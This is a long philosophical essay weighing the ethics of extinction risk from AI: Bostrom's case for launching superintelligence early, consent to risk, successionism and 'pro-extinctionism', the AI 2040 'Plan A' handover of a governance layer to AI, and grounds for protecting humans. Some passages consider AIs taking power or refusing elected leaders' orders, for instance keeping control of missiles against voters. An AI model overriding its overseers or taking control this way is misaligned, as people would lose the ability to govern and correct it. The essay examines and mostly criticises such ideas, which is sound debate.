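Suppose, as in Parfit's example of the exploding power station, that the constraint against killing one innocent person gives way when her death would save a million others. If we also count the 10¹⁶ possible people of the future, and multiply by the probability of helping them, killing her becomes permissible once it raises their chance of existing by one in ten billion, because the expected gain is then a million lives. Yet nobody would kill her to remove a one-in-ten-billion chance of an ordinary power station exploding. A constraint with this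 kind of threshold would protect her from people with ordinary aims, but not from anyone who believed that killing her would make a vast future slightly more likely.

An absolute constraint would solve this problem, but it would require us to let the power station explode. It would also need a threshold for how much risk of killing someone is allowed, because almost everything we do carries some.

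A better repair is to count toward the threshold only people who would otherwise be killed, not people who would never exist. Preventing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction then saves, in expectation, about 8,000 of the eight billion people now alive, far short of the threshold of a million. Killing one person would pass the test only if it reduced the risk of extinction by at least one in 8,000. That is still disturbing, but it permits killing only when there is a serious and well-supported threat to living people, as in the emergencies for which most people make exceptions. The repair also fits Frick's view that a possible person's happiness gives us no reason to create her.

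Some philosophers would instead limit how we add up small claims. In an example from Thomas Scanlon, a worker at a television station is trapped under equipment that gives him painful shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match that millions of people are watching. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, because no number of small disappointments outweighs an hour of agony.

This can help people living now, even though each future person would gain a whole life. An action that raises the chance of survival by one in a million gives each future person only a one-in-a-million better chance of having that life. Driving 250 miles carries roughly that risk of death, and we would not kill someone to spare any number of drivers that risk. The philosopher Emma Curran has argued along these lines that future people usually have only very weak claims on projects to prevent catastrophes.

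Discounting people's claims because each person's chance is tiny would also discount the claims of people who already exist. Removing a one-in-a-million risk of death from each of eight billion people would save about 8,000 of them. If such small claims could never be added together, we should rescue one person from certain death instead, which most people would think a mistake. A defender of living people therefore has a better argument in the difference between dying and never existing than in the size of each person's chance. She can still accept that the size of the future is a good reason to fund safety research, which requires no one's death.

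### Exposing people to danger without using them

In 1946 the United States moved the inhabitants of Bikini Atoll, in the Pacific, off their islands to test nuclear weapons there. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes the worst of these tests, the 1954 Castle Bravo explosion. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons, but it reached 15. The fallout killed an uncertain number of people and exposed more than a thousand to serious doses of radiation.

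By Quinn's distinctions, the Bikini islanders were in the way. The people downwind on other atolls were neither used nor in the way, because the test would have gone just as well if they had never existed. American scientists later studied the exposed islanders to learn what radiation does to people, which came closer to using them. But the danger was objectionable even before those studies, because the islanders had no say in whether the United States exposed them to it.

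If AI companies racing to build a superintelligence caused a disaster, most people would likewise be harmed without having been used as a means. Some people do contribute, for example by writing the text on which models learn or by rating their answers. But a farmer in Peru may contribute nothing, and the companies do not need him to succeed. If their machines killed him, the companies would not have treated him merely as a means, but that would not weaken his complaint.

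Some risks must be permissible without the agreement of those exposed to them, since otherwise nobody could drive a car or light a stove. We accept ordinary traffic partly because drivers impose small risks on one another and gain a similar freedom in return. People can also vote for lower speed limits, and courts can make a careless driver compensate his victims. A risk of extinction differs in all these respects. The farmer imposes no similar risk on the companies and has no vote where they are based, and nobody would be left to compensate or to pay. The risk is also not small if the figures in this debate are roughly right. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

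Developers can answer that they face the danger too and expect the farmer to share in the benefits. Those are good reasons to think they mean him no harm, but a captain who would drown with his passengers still needs their agreement to sail into a minefield. The people deciding may also gain more than everybody else. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found it surprisingly easy to construct cases in which a risk of a few percent would be a rational gamble for humanity. He was concerned to find that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take even greater risks.

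### The case for hurrying, for the sake of the living

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, sets aside people who might live in the distant future and argues that existing people have a strong interest in superintelligence arriving fairly soon. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. Critics compare building it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

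His simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If medicine kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching a superintelligence that would kill everyone with probability *x* then increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or if *x* is below about 97 percent. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33 percent.

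Launching later is also an option, because safety research could reduce the danger while people waited. If the risk began at 50 percent and fell by a tenth each year, the best launch date under Bostrom's formula would be about nine years away, when the risk would be about 19 percent. If it began at 20 percent, the wait would be only eight months. After these waits, the safety gained in another year would no longer make up for the ordinary deaths during that year.

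The wait is longer under the more realistic assumption that people are cautious with their lives. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of superhuman work exists, when researchers can test the system itself. He therefore leans toward developing the capability quickly, then perhaps pausing for a few months or years before using it fully, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the analysis does not support any particular policy, since a badly designed pause could drive the work into secrecy or turn into a permanent ban.

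Concern for people living now can favour gambling with all their lives, which reverses the usual debate about sacrificing the present for the future. Bostrom observed in 2003 that utilitarians who care about existing people should give more weight to speed. The total view, which counts 10³⁸ potential lives a century, implies that we should wait as long as it takes to make AI safe.

Bostrom's surgery analogy is weakest on consent. A surgeon needs a patient's permission even for an operation that would greatly increase the patient's life expectancy. Here eight billion people would undergo a single operation, and nobody could refuse it individually. Bostrom acknowledges that their interests differ. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so an early launch suits them better than it suits a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. He suggests giving extra weight to the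 worse off, which would favour an earlier date, but weighing people's interests is not the same as getting their consent.

The simple model also adds up years across people. Bostrom notes that the model's risk figure could represent the *fraction* of humanity that would die, instead of the chance that everyone would. A launch certain to kill nine people in ten and give the survivors 1,400 years each would then be acceptable under the model, because the average would rise from 40 years to 140. Rawls's objection to utilitarianism applies in full, since the survivors' extra centuries do nothing for the people who died. If each person faced the same 90 percent risk, everyone would at least have a chance of surviving, although most people would still refuse the launch.

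In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic complained that the calculation assumed away "almost all moral and practical problems" and that people would quote it to support acceleration anyway. In what appears to be his reply, Bostrom says that he would not defend this perspective as the correct one, but that it might deserve a place in a moral parliament. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the acceleration he finds in the paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and writes that his chances of reaching 65 depend heavily on the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

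Bostrom's best point is that a pause also imposes something on people who have not agreed to it. A woman of 80 with a failing heart might have lived for centuries if the cure had come in time. If the only reason for delay were the 10³⁸ lives that a century of the far future might contain, she could fairly call herself one of Herzen's caryatids. But no patient is entitled to a drug whose manufacture might poison the whole city. Her neighbours could refuse to let the factory open until it was safe, and could justify this to her by pointing to the danger to themselves and to her own grandchildren. They would owe her their best efforts to make it safe quickly and, in the meantime, to find a less dangerous way to treat her heart.

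## Do longtermists themselves want humanity replaced?

The future people in longtermists' calculations do not have to be human. Bostrom's 10³⁸ potential lives, for example, were simulated minds. Torres therefore thinks that journalists who write about successionists such as Sutton and Faggella have noticed only part of a larger movement. According to *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026), many people in Silicon Valley reject succession by AI but still want posthumans to replace biological humans, and hope to become those posthumans themselves.

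Torres calls two groups pro-extinctionist. Successionists want AIs that would displace us, Torres writes, "like an invasive species let loose on an island". The other group wants a superintelligence that serves its makers, so that it can help them merge with machines or move their minds onto computers. Torres expects the two groups to argue in public about which kind of extinction is best.

### TESCREAL and pro-extinctionism

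Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings with technology. Extropians and cosmists hope to settle space and create new kinds of minds there, and singularitarians expect people to build a superintelligence soon. Rationalism here means a community, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose members try to reason better. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with the evidence they have. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres traced the movements back to twentieth-century eugenics. Torres now also uses the word more loosely, as "just a name for the dominant, orthodox Silicon Valley worldview".

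Torres defines pro-extinctionism as a plan in which people first create or become a posthuman species, and that species then replaces humanity. Someone who wants the first step without the second holds what Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres finds this view implausible because biological humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources posthumans wanted.

The evidence comes from statements by prominent people. Altman, who hopes that people will merge with machines, has signed up with a company to have his brain digitised if he dies too soon. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that faster medical progress might let us "radically modify human biology". He added that digital minds might someday help humanity escape its physical limits, though with risks. Yudkowsky once wondered aloud whether people are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around. Torres reports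 that he also likened keeping biological humans in a posthuman world to deliberately having a disabled child.

Altman's arrangements for his own brain show only what he wants for himself. Amodei was describing a possibility, and Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out. Yudkowsky's remarks are better evidence, because he gives a reason for not continuing the species. But his comparison is about which children to have, and parents who think it wrong to choose a disabled child do not usually think it acceptable to kill disabled people.

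For the second step, Torres relies mostly on a prediction about what posthumans would do to us. But people can bring about a result they don't want. It would be odd to call a council pro-death for building a motorway, even if its engineers had warned that somebody would die on it, because the council doesn't want anybody to die. Torres could fairly answer that the council is still responsible for deaths it was told to expect. That is a good criticism of anyone who promises coexistence without explaining what would protect the people who stayed human.

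### What the label hides

In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), James Hughes and Eli Sennesh object that the TESCREAL label groups together people with very different politics, including left-wing transhumanists, and that the account of how they are linked resembles a conspiracy theory.

The label also makes it easy to confuse shared assumptions with shared aims. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both assume that machines may soon surpass us and that our descendants may settle the stars. But Yudkowsky believes that a superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone, and he wants the research stopped, while Andreessen believes that sick people whom AI could have cured will die if it is delayed. Many effective altruists give money for malaria nets and have no opinion about uploading.

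Torres and Gebru have noticed a real overlap in assumptions, which an outsider who hears Yudkowsky and Andreessen argue could easily miss. The acronym TESCREAL helps trace where ideas came from, but it is poor evidence of what a particular person wants to happen to humanity.

Häggström, a longtermist, has criticised successionists in an article that Torres cites as an example of misplaced focus. His criticism shows that a longtermist can oppose handing the world to alien machines, which Torres never denied. Torres claims only that many opponents of successionism would welcome a world of transformed humans. Assessing that claim requires knowing what longtermists mean by "humanity".

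### Whose potential?

Bostrom defines existential risk as the risk of losing intelligent life that originated on Earth, or its potential. The definition does not mention human beings, and both uploaded people and AIs would count as such life.

In a 2013 paper, Bostrom also listed "permanent stagnation" as a kind of existential catastrophe. This means that humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, the stage at which it has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as is possible. On Bostrom's definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if eight billion ordinary humans lived contentedly, with roughly our technology, until the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable. It need not be one if people gradually turned themselves into posthumans and nobody had a biological body by the year 3000.

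Most people would find that surprising, and it supports Torres better than anything Altman has said. Bostrom is comparing what the contented people had with what they could have had, which does not imply that their lives would be worthless. We might likewise say that a gifted pianist who never played had wasted her talent, without thinking her life was bad. But if somebody proposed to rescue humanity from such a "catastrophe" against its will, the people living in it could fairly ask who had been harmed.

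The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He does not think only humans count, and if we gave rise to new kinds of moral agents, he would include them in "humanity". He puts human beings at the centre because they are the only creatures we know of that can respond to moral reasons. He suspects that keeping humanity for ever as it is now would squander much of its potential. But he proposes that we first make ourselves safe, then reflect for as long as we need before we do anything irreversible, which would include ending biological humanity.

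William MacAskill is more explicit in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He thinks grouping an AI takeover with other extinction threats is a mistake. If a pandemic killed everybody, civilisation would end, but after a takeover it would continue under the machines, and the question would be how good that civilisation was. MacAskill wants to prevent a takeover, but a reader could fairly conclude that his reason has more to do with the machines' values than with the loss of our species.

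In a 2023 history of ideas about extinction, Torres distinguished terminal extinction, in which our species disappears forever, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill all want to avoid final extinction, but their definitions leave open whether terminal extinction would be bad. This does not mean that they want our species to disappear, but their definitions give no grounds for protecting it if successors were to displace it.

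### Does changing people replace them?

Longtermists who are also transhumanists commonly argue that voluntary change is not replacement, just as a girl who grows up is not replaced by a woman. Palaeontologists similarly speak of "pseudoextinction" when a species disappears by evolving into another, since its line continues. In *Transhumanist Values*, written in the early 2000s, Bostrom said that ideally everybody should have the opportunity to become posthuman, and he accepted that some people would rather stay as they are.

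This defence is sound if the person who changes is still there afterwards. Someone who took a drug that doubled their memory clearly would be, but it is less clear that someone who was uploaded would be, because that depends on Moravec's belief that a person is a pattern. If he was wrong, humanity could consent to uploading and die out without anyone realising, because the copies would sincerely report that all had gone well.

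Even if uploading works, "voluntary" can cover very different situations. Suppose first that anybody may upload and one person in ten declines. Of eight billion people, 800 million keep their biological bodies, so biological humans do not go extinct. But uploads can copy themselves. If each of the other 7.2 billion ends up as ten people with a vote each, there will be 72 billion digital voters. Biological humans will still have their votes, but they will be about 1 percent of the electorate and will have lost most of their power.

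Nobody treats these 800 million people as means as long as they can safely refuse to upload. If the digital majority cut off their food to get their farmland, it would be removing them as obstacles, in Quinn's sense. Anyone who then uploaded to avoid starving would have been coerced.

In a second future, biological humans survive in comfort but lose power to an AI that governs them. *Axios* reported in late 2026 that Musk expects superintelligence to leave people "like pet Labradors". Most Labrador owners do not treat their dogs merely as means. They pay the vet's bills and grieve when the dog dies, but they also decide where it lives and whether it has puppies. People, unlike dogs, would have lost a say they once had in such decisions. The AI would wrong them by denying them that say, even though it was not using them for anything. It would be using them if it kept them for their labour,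 as the superintelligence in Stock's story does.

In a third future, no biological humans remain. This is terminal extinction however it came about, but how it came about matters most to the people involved. Everyone might have chosen to upload and survived it, so that nobody died. The last generation might have chosen to have no children, as Shiller proposes. Or posthumans who wanted the energy might have killed the people who declined to join them. Those victims would have been in the way, and killing them would be murder whether or not anyone had also used them.

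Someone could welcome the first of these histories and be horrified by the last, so "pro-extinctionism" is too broad a name for people who favour uploading. But Torres is right that a world that begins with free choice could end in killing, because the 800 million would depend on the goodwill of 72 billion minds that did not need them.

### Plan A

The fullest recent account of a good future by people who worry about AI is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in July 2026. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* describes Plan A, which the group recommends but does not predict. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. It would have arrived in 2030 if they had done nothing. The authors told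 Axios (*First look*, 2026) that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down. They put the probability that AI will cause human extinction at 10 to 30 percent, according to a Japanese report, ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not listed as an author, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), speaking only for himself. The two governments take joint control of the supply of AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5 percent of existing chips, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. In the mid-2030s they stop AI development at about the level of the greatest human geniuses. These AIs work inside guarded buildings, mostly on alignment, the problem of making AIs reliably do what people want. They also make everyone rich, with a yearly payment to each citizen rising from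 $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices.

The plan cannot stay at this stage forever, because treaties break down and somebody may be training a dangerous AI on the missing 1.5 percent of chips. The forecasters think such a secret project would need more than a decade to succeed. So once people are very certain the AIs are aligned, perhaps around 2040, they hand over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the "policy layer". The American president and the Chinese leader would still make everyday decisions. But if one of them attempted a coup, or tried to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse.

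Torres says that under the same plan we willingly hand over all the power, and our only role is to build the superintelligence and tell it to make paradise. This description leaves out the policy layer and the years in which people decide what values the AIs should have. Nothing in Alexander's account requires biological humans to disappear. If he got his way, they would be alive, probably cured of ageing, and extremely well off.

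But the division into layers may matter less than Alexander suggests. Suppose that in 2045 seventy percent of voters in both countries want the missiles back under human control. If the AIs return them, people are still sovereign and the AIs are something like incorruptible guards. If the AIs refuse because voters might misuse the missiles, elected leaders govern only with the AIs' permission. Alexander writes that people would give AIs the "final say" over these levers, which suggests that the AIs could refuse. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, praise the plan for "keeping the whole thing reversible" during the decade before superintelligence, but voters would need that reversibility most after the handover.

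### Alexander's letter to Pinker

In September 2026 Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about whether AI could destroy humanity. Pinker declined and replied in an open letter. According to a Chinese report, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he believes doomsday scenarios are based on confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate. He recommended careful engineering, independent oversight and human control.

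In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander first addresses a different question, whether machines will exceed us at all. Pinker had argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that anyone can extrapolate from animals to people to superintelligence. Alexander replies that some comparisons are clear even when the word used to make them is vague. It may be hard to say whether a short fat man is bigger than a tall thin one, but a cruise ship is bigger than either. He says that GPT-6 is likewise plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just before the human level.

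Critics focused on a later passage in which Alexander contrasts Plan A with a permanent ban on AI smarter than humans, which he says would consign us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres quotes this passage, takes it to mean that failing to build superintelligence would itself be an existential catastrophe, and counts Alexander as a pro-extinctionist. Another reader, Will Solfiac, was shocked to learn how many AI safety people "actually prefer human disempowerment" to ordinary human progress.

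The "childhood" half of the phrase does sound like Bostrom's permanent stagnation, but "early grave" suggests a fear of extinction. In his essay on Plan A, Alexander lists nuclear war, engineered pandemics and falling birth rates among the dangers from which AI could save us. He wants superintelligence partly because he thinks people may die out without it, which counts against calling him a pro-extinctionist. Solfiac's charge fits him better, since he would accept a loss of human power in return for safety.

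Alexander's choice between two visions also leaves out a ban that people could later lift. He accepts delay in principle, since he would let aligned AIs take until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence was safe, once they controlled the weapons. A supporter of a long moratorium could ask why people shouldn't have that long too, and Alexander would have to answer that he does not trust people to keep the peace until then.

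### Handover and self-determination

In *Against Against Handover*, Alexander separates his position from that of "true" successionists, who would let AI kill people or override their interests, which he calls "very bad". His own view, "handoverism", is that people should put their own interests first, but that aligned AIs in positions of control might serve those interests best. He compares the state to a service provider. He argues that we would let robots collect rubbish if they did it more safely than people, and he sees no reason to exempt legislators or the president, who is also a public servant. He asks readers to imagine an election in which a perfectly honest AI stands for president against four ordinary politicians and has the policies closest to the reader's own.

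Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, objects to the version she thinks Alexander prefers, in which people decide that a godlike AI is aligned and then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". She doubts that anyone could establish that the AI was aligned. Her main complaint is that, even if they could, people would become the comfortable inhabitants of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided. She cannot see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have agreed to the arrangement.

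The comparison with rubbish collection supports Teslo more than Alexander, because a town can dismiss its contractor. Voters could also dismiss an AI president after four years, so electing one would be compatible with governing ourselves. Giving a superintelligence permanent control would not be, even if every adult alive in 2040 agreed, because a girl born in 2041 would grow up under a ruler she had not chosen and could never remove. If the ruler loved her for her own sake and used her for nothing, she would not be a mere means, but she could still complain that it had denied her a say in her future.

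But Alexander asks Teslo who would command the machines once they replace workers and soldiers. Would-be dictators fail today partly because enough of the workers and soldiers they need would refuse to help. If the president commanded the machines, he could stage a coup whenever he liked. If orders also needed approval from the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, this small group could divide the world among themselves. Alexander considers giving each citizen a cryptographic key, so that the machines would act only when 51 percent of voters approved, but he doubts any government would adopt this. He would prefer AI soldiers that believe in democracy themselves.

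Teslo could accept those soldiers and still reject the godlike AI. A soldier who refuses to fire on a parliament is vetoing one kind of order, not writing the laws. Machines with the same limited veto would protect self-government if they still obeyed lawful orders and citizens could change their instructions. But a machine strong enough to stop any coup would also be strong enough to carry one out.

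By December 2026 the heads of AI companies were rejecting the idea of handing control to AI. *Axios* had reported that many people at Anthropic wanted humanity to surrender some of its decisions to superintelligence. Amodei, one of Torres's main examples of a pro-extinctionist, replied that turning over governance to AI was "a terrible idea". In the reply, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Being Against Handoverism*, Amodei wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better decisions, and that even if they were right, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. Mowshowitz thinks this matches what Amodei has said elsewhere, though he wonders what democratic control of superintelligence would mean in practice.

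Mowshowitz also dislikes handover, but the only better alternative he knows of is not building superintelligent AI. Teslo met someone at a large AI company who shared this view but had drawn no practical conclusion from it. He told her that he didn't prefer rule by a benevolent AI but could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed, and that nobody could now stop it from being built. If Mowshowitz is right about the alternatives, anyone who wants people to keep governing themselves has a reason to support at least a long moratorium, even if Alexander would call that period a childhood.

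## What could justify protecting human beings as such?

A long moratorium would put the people who exist now ahead of minds that nobody has built yet. Google's co-founder Larry Page has called this sort of preference a prejudice. At Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, Page accused him of being a "specieist" who favoured humans over the digital life of the future. Musk replied that he was pro-human and liked humanity, according to a Business Insider report that Scott Alexander discusses in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). Musk accepted the label but gave no reason that someone who preferred robots would have to take seriously.

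### Why species alone is a weak ground

The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). The word means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. Singer argued that if a rat and a child would feel the same pain, discounting the rat's pain because of its species is as arbitrary as discounting a child's because of her race.

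Suppose geneticists discovered that the people of one mountain valley descended from a separate line of early humans and could not have children with anyone outside it. By a common definition, they would be another species. They would still farm, argue and teach their children to read, and nobody would think the discovery made it acceptable to experiment on them. Skin cells in a dish, on the other hand, are biologically human, but a technician can throw them away.

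So species membership alone cannot justify protecting us. But Page's charge was also hasty, because he accused Musk of slighting *future* digital life, which has no interests yet for anyone to discount. Similarly, a couple who stop at two children are not prejudiced against a third. To show that Musk should welcome digital minds, Page would also need to claim that we ought to create the best minds we can, which person-affecting views deny. His charge would be much stronger against somebody who ignored the suffering of an existing conscious AI because it was not human.

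### Price and dignity

Kant gave a reason to protect people that does not mention species. In the *Groundwork*, he divided things into those with a price, which can be replaced by an equivalent, and those with a dignity, which have no equivalent. He held that people have dignity, which rules out replacing ten billion people with ten billion AIs, however much happier the AIs would be.

For Kant, as in his formula of humanity, dignity depends on the capacity to reason and act morally, not on species. He took seriously the possibility of rational life on other planets. An AI with that capacity would therefore have dignity for the same reason as the engineer who built it. It would be wrong for her to delete the AI to free a server, or for the AI to starve her to free a field. Neither would lose anything by recognising the other's dignity, because dignity does not run out when more beings have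 it.

That makes Kant's ground a good defence against being used, even by a mind far greater than ours, but a poor defence of humanity's future. If the last generation of humans chose to have no children and died in comfort, nobody would have violated anyone's dignity, and the AIs in a world of moral AIs would have just as much dignity as humans do. Like other views based on reasoning, Kant's is also hard to apply to newborn babies, who cannot yet reason.

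### Made in the image of God

Catholic teaching gives another reason. It holds that God made human beings in his image and that each has dignity simply by existing, whatever their abilities. This includes babies and people with advanced dementia. In 2024 the Vatican's doctrinal office called this dignity infinite and said no circumstance can take it away.

The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) applies this tradition to AI. Leo XIV signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum novarum*, an encyclical on the condition of factory workers. Leo XIII called it shameful to use men as things for gain, or to value them only for their muscle. In a passage quoted by Vox, Leo XIV fears that AI threatens human dignity through "new forms of dehumanization". He also tells readers that they have a "pressing duty to remain profoundly human".

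Leo says that AI is not "inherently evil" but cannot be morally neutral either. He calls for regulation and open intellectual property so that a few very rich people do not end up controlling it. He adds that AI is not human and cannot replace what is valuable about humans, and that treating it as a god would be idolatry.

For a believer, the image of God is a stronger ground for dignity than Kant's in two respects. It protects people who cannot reason, and it does not weaken when a cleverer being arrives, because the dignity never depended on cleverness. It also need not be restricted to one species, since Catholics already believe that angels are rational persons. But they believe that God created the angels, and a programmer cannot give a machine God's image by making it articulate.

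The obvious weakness of the pope's argument is that it depends on God having made us in his image. Someone who doesn't believe this can still agree that a woman with dementia has as much dignity as her doctor, but will have to find another reason for it. Governments that regulate AI on behalf of people of every religion and none have the same difficulty, since they can adopt the pope's conclusion more easily than his premise.

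Some people in Silicon Valley describe AI in religious terms. A founder of AGI House, a shared home for software developers near San Francisco, told the *New York Times* that AI would achieve what many religions expect of their gods, and that its arrival was something like the Second Coming. In *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, a personal essay for The Hastings Center, the bioethicist Gregory Kaebnick responds with a question from Plato's *Euthyphro*: are good things good because God chooses them, or does God choose them because they are good? A believer can call this a false choice, since God and goodness are inseparable. Nobody can say that about an AI, because it is easy to imagine one choosing something bad, such as enslaving or destroying humanity. Even if AI became as powerful as a god, we would still have to ask whether its choices were good.

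Kaebnick is writing about regulation and does not discuss the source of human dignity, but his argument rules out an inference that some successionists are tempted to make. If a superintelligence concluded that the Earth would be better without us, its intelligence would be a reason to listen to its arguments but would not make its conclusion true.

### Dignity for posthumans

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) argues that people can extend dignity beyond humanity without taking it from anyone. It opposes "bioconservatives" such as Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama, who feared that enhancement technologies would undermine human dignity and wanted broad bans on them.

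Bostrom separated two fears held by bioconservatives. One is that being posthuman would itself be degrading. Bioconservatives often cite *Brave New World*, but Bostrom pointed out that its rulers deliberately stunt most of the population, so it is hardly a story about enhancement. The other fear is that posthumans would enslave or kill ordinary people. He replied that societies already contain people of very unequal strength and talent, and that laws stop the strong from enslaving the weak. Western societies have also extended full moral status to more people, first beyond noblemen and later beyond white men, and they could extend it again.

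Bostrom located dignity in what a being is and what it could become, and gave no weight to its ancestry. In his summary on Radio Bostrom, which publishes readings of his papers, he says this view removes a "distortive double standard" from our moral vision. Under that standard, we accept the changes that clothes, schools and vaccines have made in us but recoil from similar changes in the future, although a hunter-gatherer might think us posthuman already.

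Bostrom answers the first fear well, but his reply to the second is weaker. Laws restrain a strong man because the police and his neighbours are together stronger than he is. They might not be stronger than a posthuman or a superintelligence. A wide concept of dignity defines powerful beings' obligations to weaker ones, but somebody still has to persuade or compel them to meet those obligations.

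### Which side are you on?

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that people could favour humanity without a theory of dignity. In *The Human Prejudice* (Williams, 2006), a late lecture published after his death, he argued that giving up the old belief that humans have a special place in the cosmos does not make us insignificant, as many people infer. If the universe has no point of view, we can be neither significant nor insignificant from its point of view. Our lives can matter or fail to matter only from our own perspective, and he saw nothing mistaken about their mattering to us.

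This answers Sutton, who asks people to look at succession from the point of view of the universe. Williams was equally suspicious of an imaginary observer who feels everyone's suffering impartially. He thought that anyone who took in all the suffering on Earth and acted on it would want to destroy the planet. The argument is unfair to an observer who also feels all the joy, but it shows how far from wise such an observer's reactions might be.

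Williams also thought that we act on our preference for humans all the time. In his example, described in the teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building and send all the help we can for that reason alone, without first asking how rational they are. Cora Diamond, an American philosopher, had made a similar point about the dead in an essay on eating meat. We don't eat people who die in car accidents, even though they have no interests left and the meat might be excellent. For Diamond, seeing something as a human being already includes seeing that it is not food. In a later paper, *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice* (2018), she argues that readers have misunderstood Williams's essay.

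In Williams's best-known case, benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens study our history and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve unless they remove us. Some people might side with the aliens, and Williams thought the right question to ask those people was "Which side are you on?"

Singer objected that people ask Williams's question in wars and ethnic conflicts too, usually to make anyone with doubts look like a traitor. He is right that the question is not an argument. Williams would probably have agreed, since his point was that we have no further arguments to give here and that our loyalty to one another does not need one.

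### The comparison with family

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, reaches a similar position in *Why I Am Not a Successionist*. Her opponents usually ask why only biological humans should have value, and she concedes that that claim would be hard to defend. She opposes successionism because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family to strangers with similar qualities. She would not kill or sterilise her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place.

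She does not want humanity to stay as it is, and would accept very gradual improvement if each generation came from the last and endorsed the change, much as our ancestors slowly became human. She contrasts this with an imagined case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and inherit the planet. The llamas may be admirable, but no chimpanzee had any reason to want this. She also says that she values her children whether or not they produce grandchildren, so on her view no generation is merely a stage on the way to a better one.

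But killing or sterilising a stranger to make room for someone better would be just as wrong as doing it to a sister, so affection cannot be what makes it wrong in the family example. Family feeling makes a difference when nobody's rights are at stake. A father may spend his savings on his own daughter's education even if the girl next door is cleverer, but he may not steal from that girl.

### Would the same reasoning excuse racism?

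A racist could make the same argument as Panickssery. He too prefers his own kind, and he may think the preference is innate. Calling the preference hardwired does not justify it, because people probably also have a hardwired tendency to hate their rivals, and most of us try to control that tendency.

Williams answered that racists seldom treat race itself as a reason. They claim that the people they despise are stupid or dishonest, and these claims are false. "It's a human being" is different because it works as a reason without any such support. But some racists have said that a man's colour was reason enough, and they would still have been wrong if all of them had said it. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against Singer and against Julian Savulescu, who complained that Williams underestimated the similarity to racism and ignored how arbitrary species membership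 is.

The complaint about arbitrariness is the weaker of the two. A mother has special reasons to look after her son, even though it is an accident that he is hers. But those reasons come from their relationship, and most human beings have never met. All humans share something looser, something like a common history and common needs and fears. This seems to lie somewhere between what a family shares and what people of one race share, so the comparison with family cannot by itself justify protecting human beings as such.

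A more useful test of the preference for human beings is what it leads people to do. A Welsh-speaking couple who bring up their children in Welsh, and who would grieve if the language died, do no wrong to people who speak only English, but they would if they ran the local hospital and made English speakers wait longer. Similarly, people who want human beings to have a future do no wrong to a conscious AI, but they would if they denied it relief from pain because it is not human. Public officials have less freedom than parents to act on such preferences. A fire officer may not send the engine to her brother's house first, and a government with artificial citizens could not simply put the human ones ahead.

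Alexander gives his own version of the alien example in *Should The Future Be Human?* A fleet is coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources, and we might be able to stop it with a microbe or a computer virus. He bets that even Page would support using it, although the aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious. He adds that nobody would call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people, and asks why resisting the aliens should be called speciesism.

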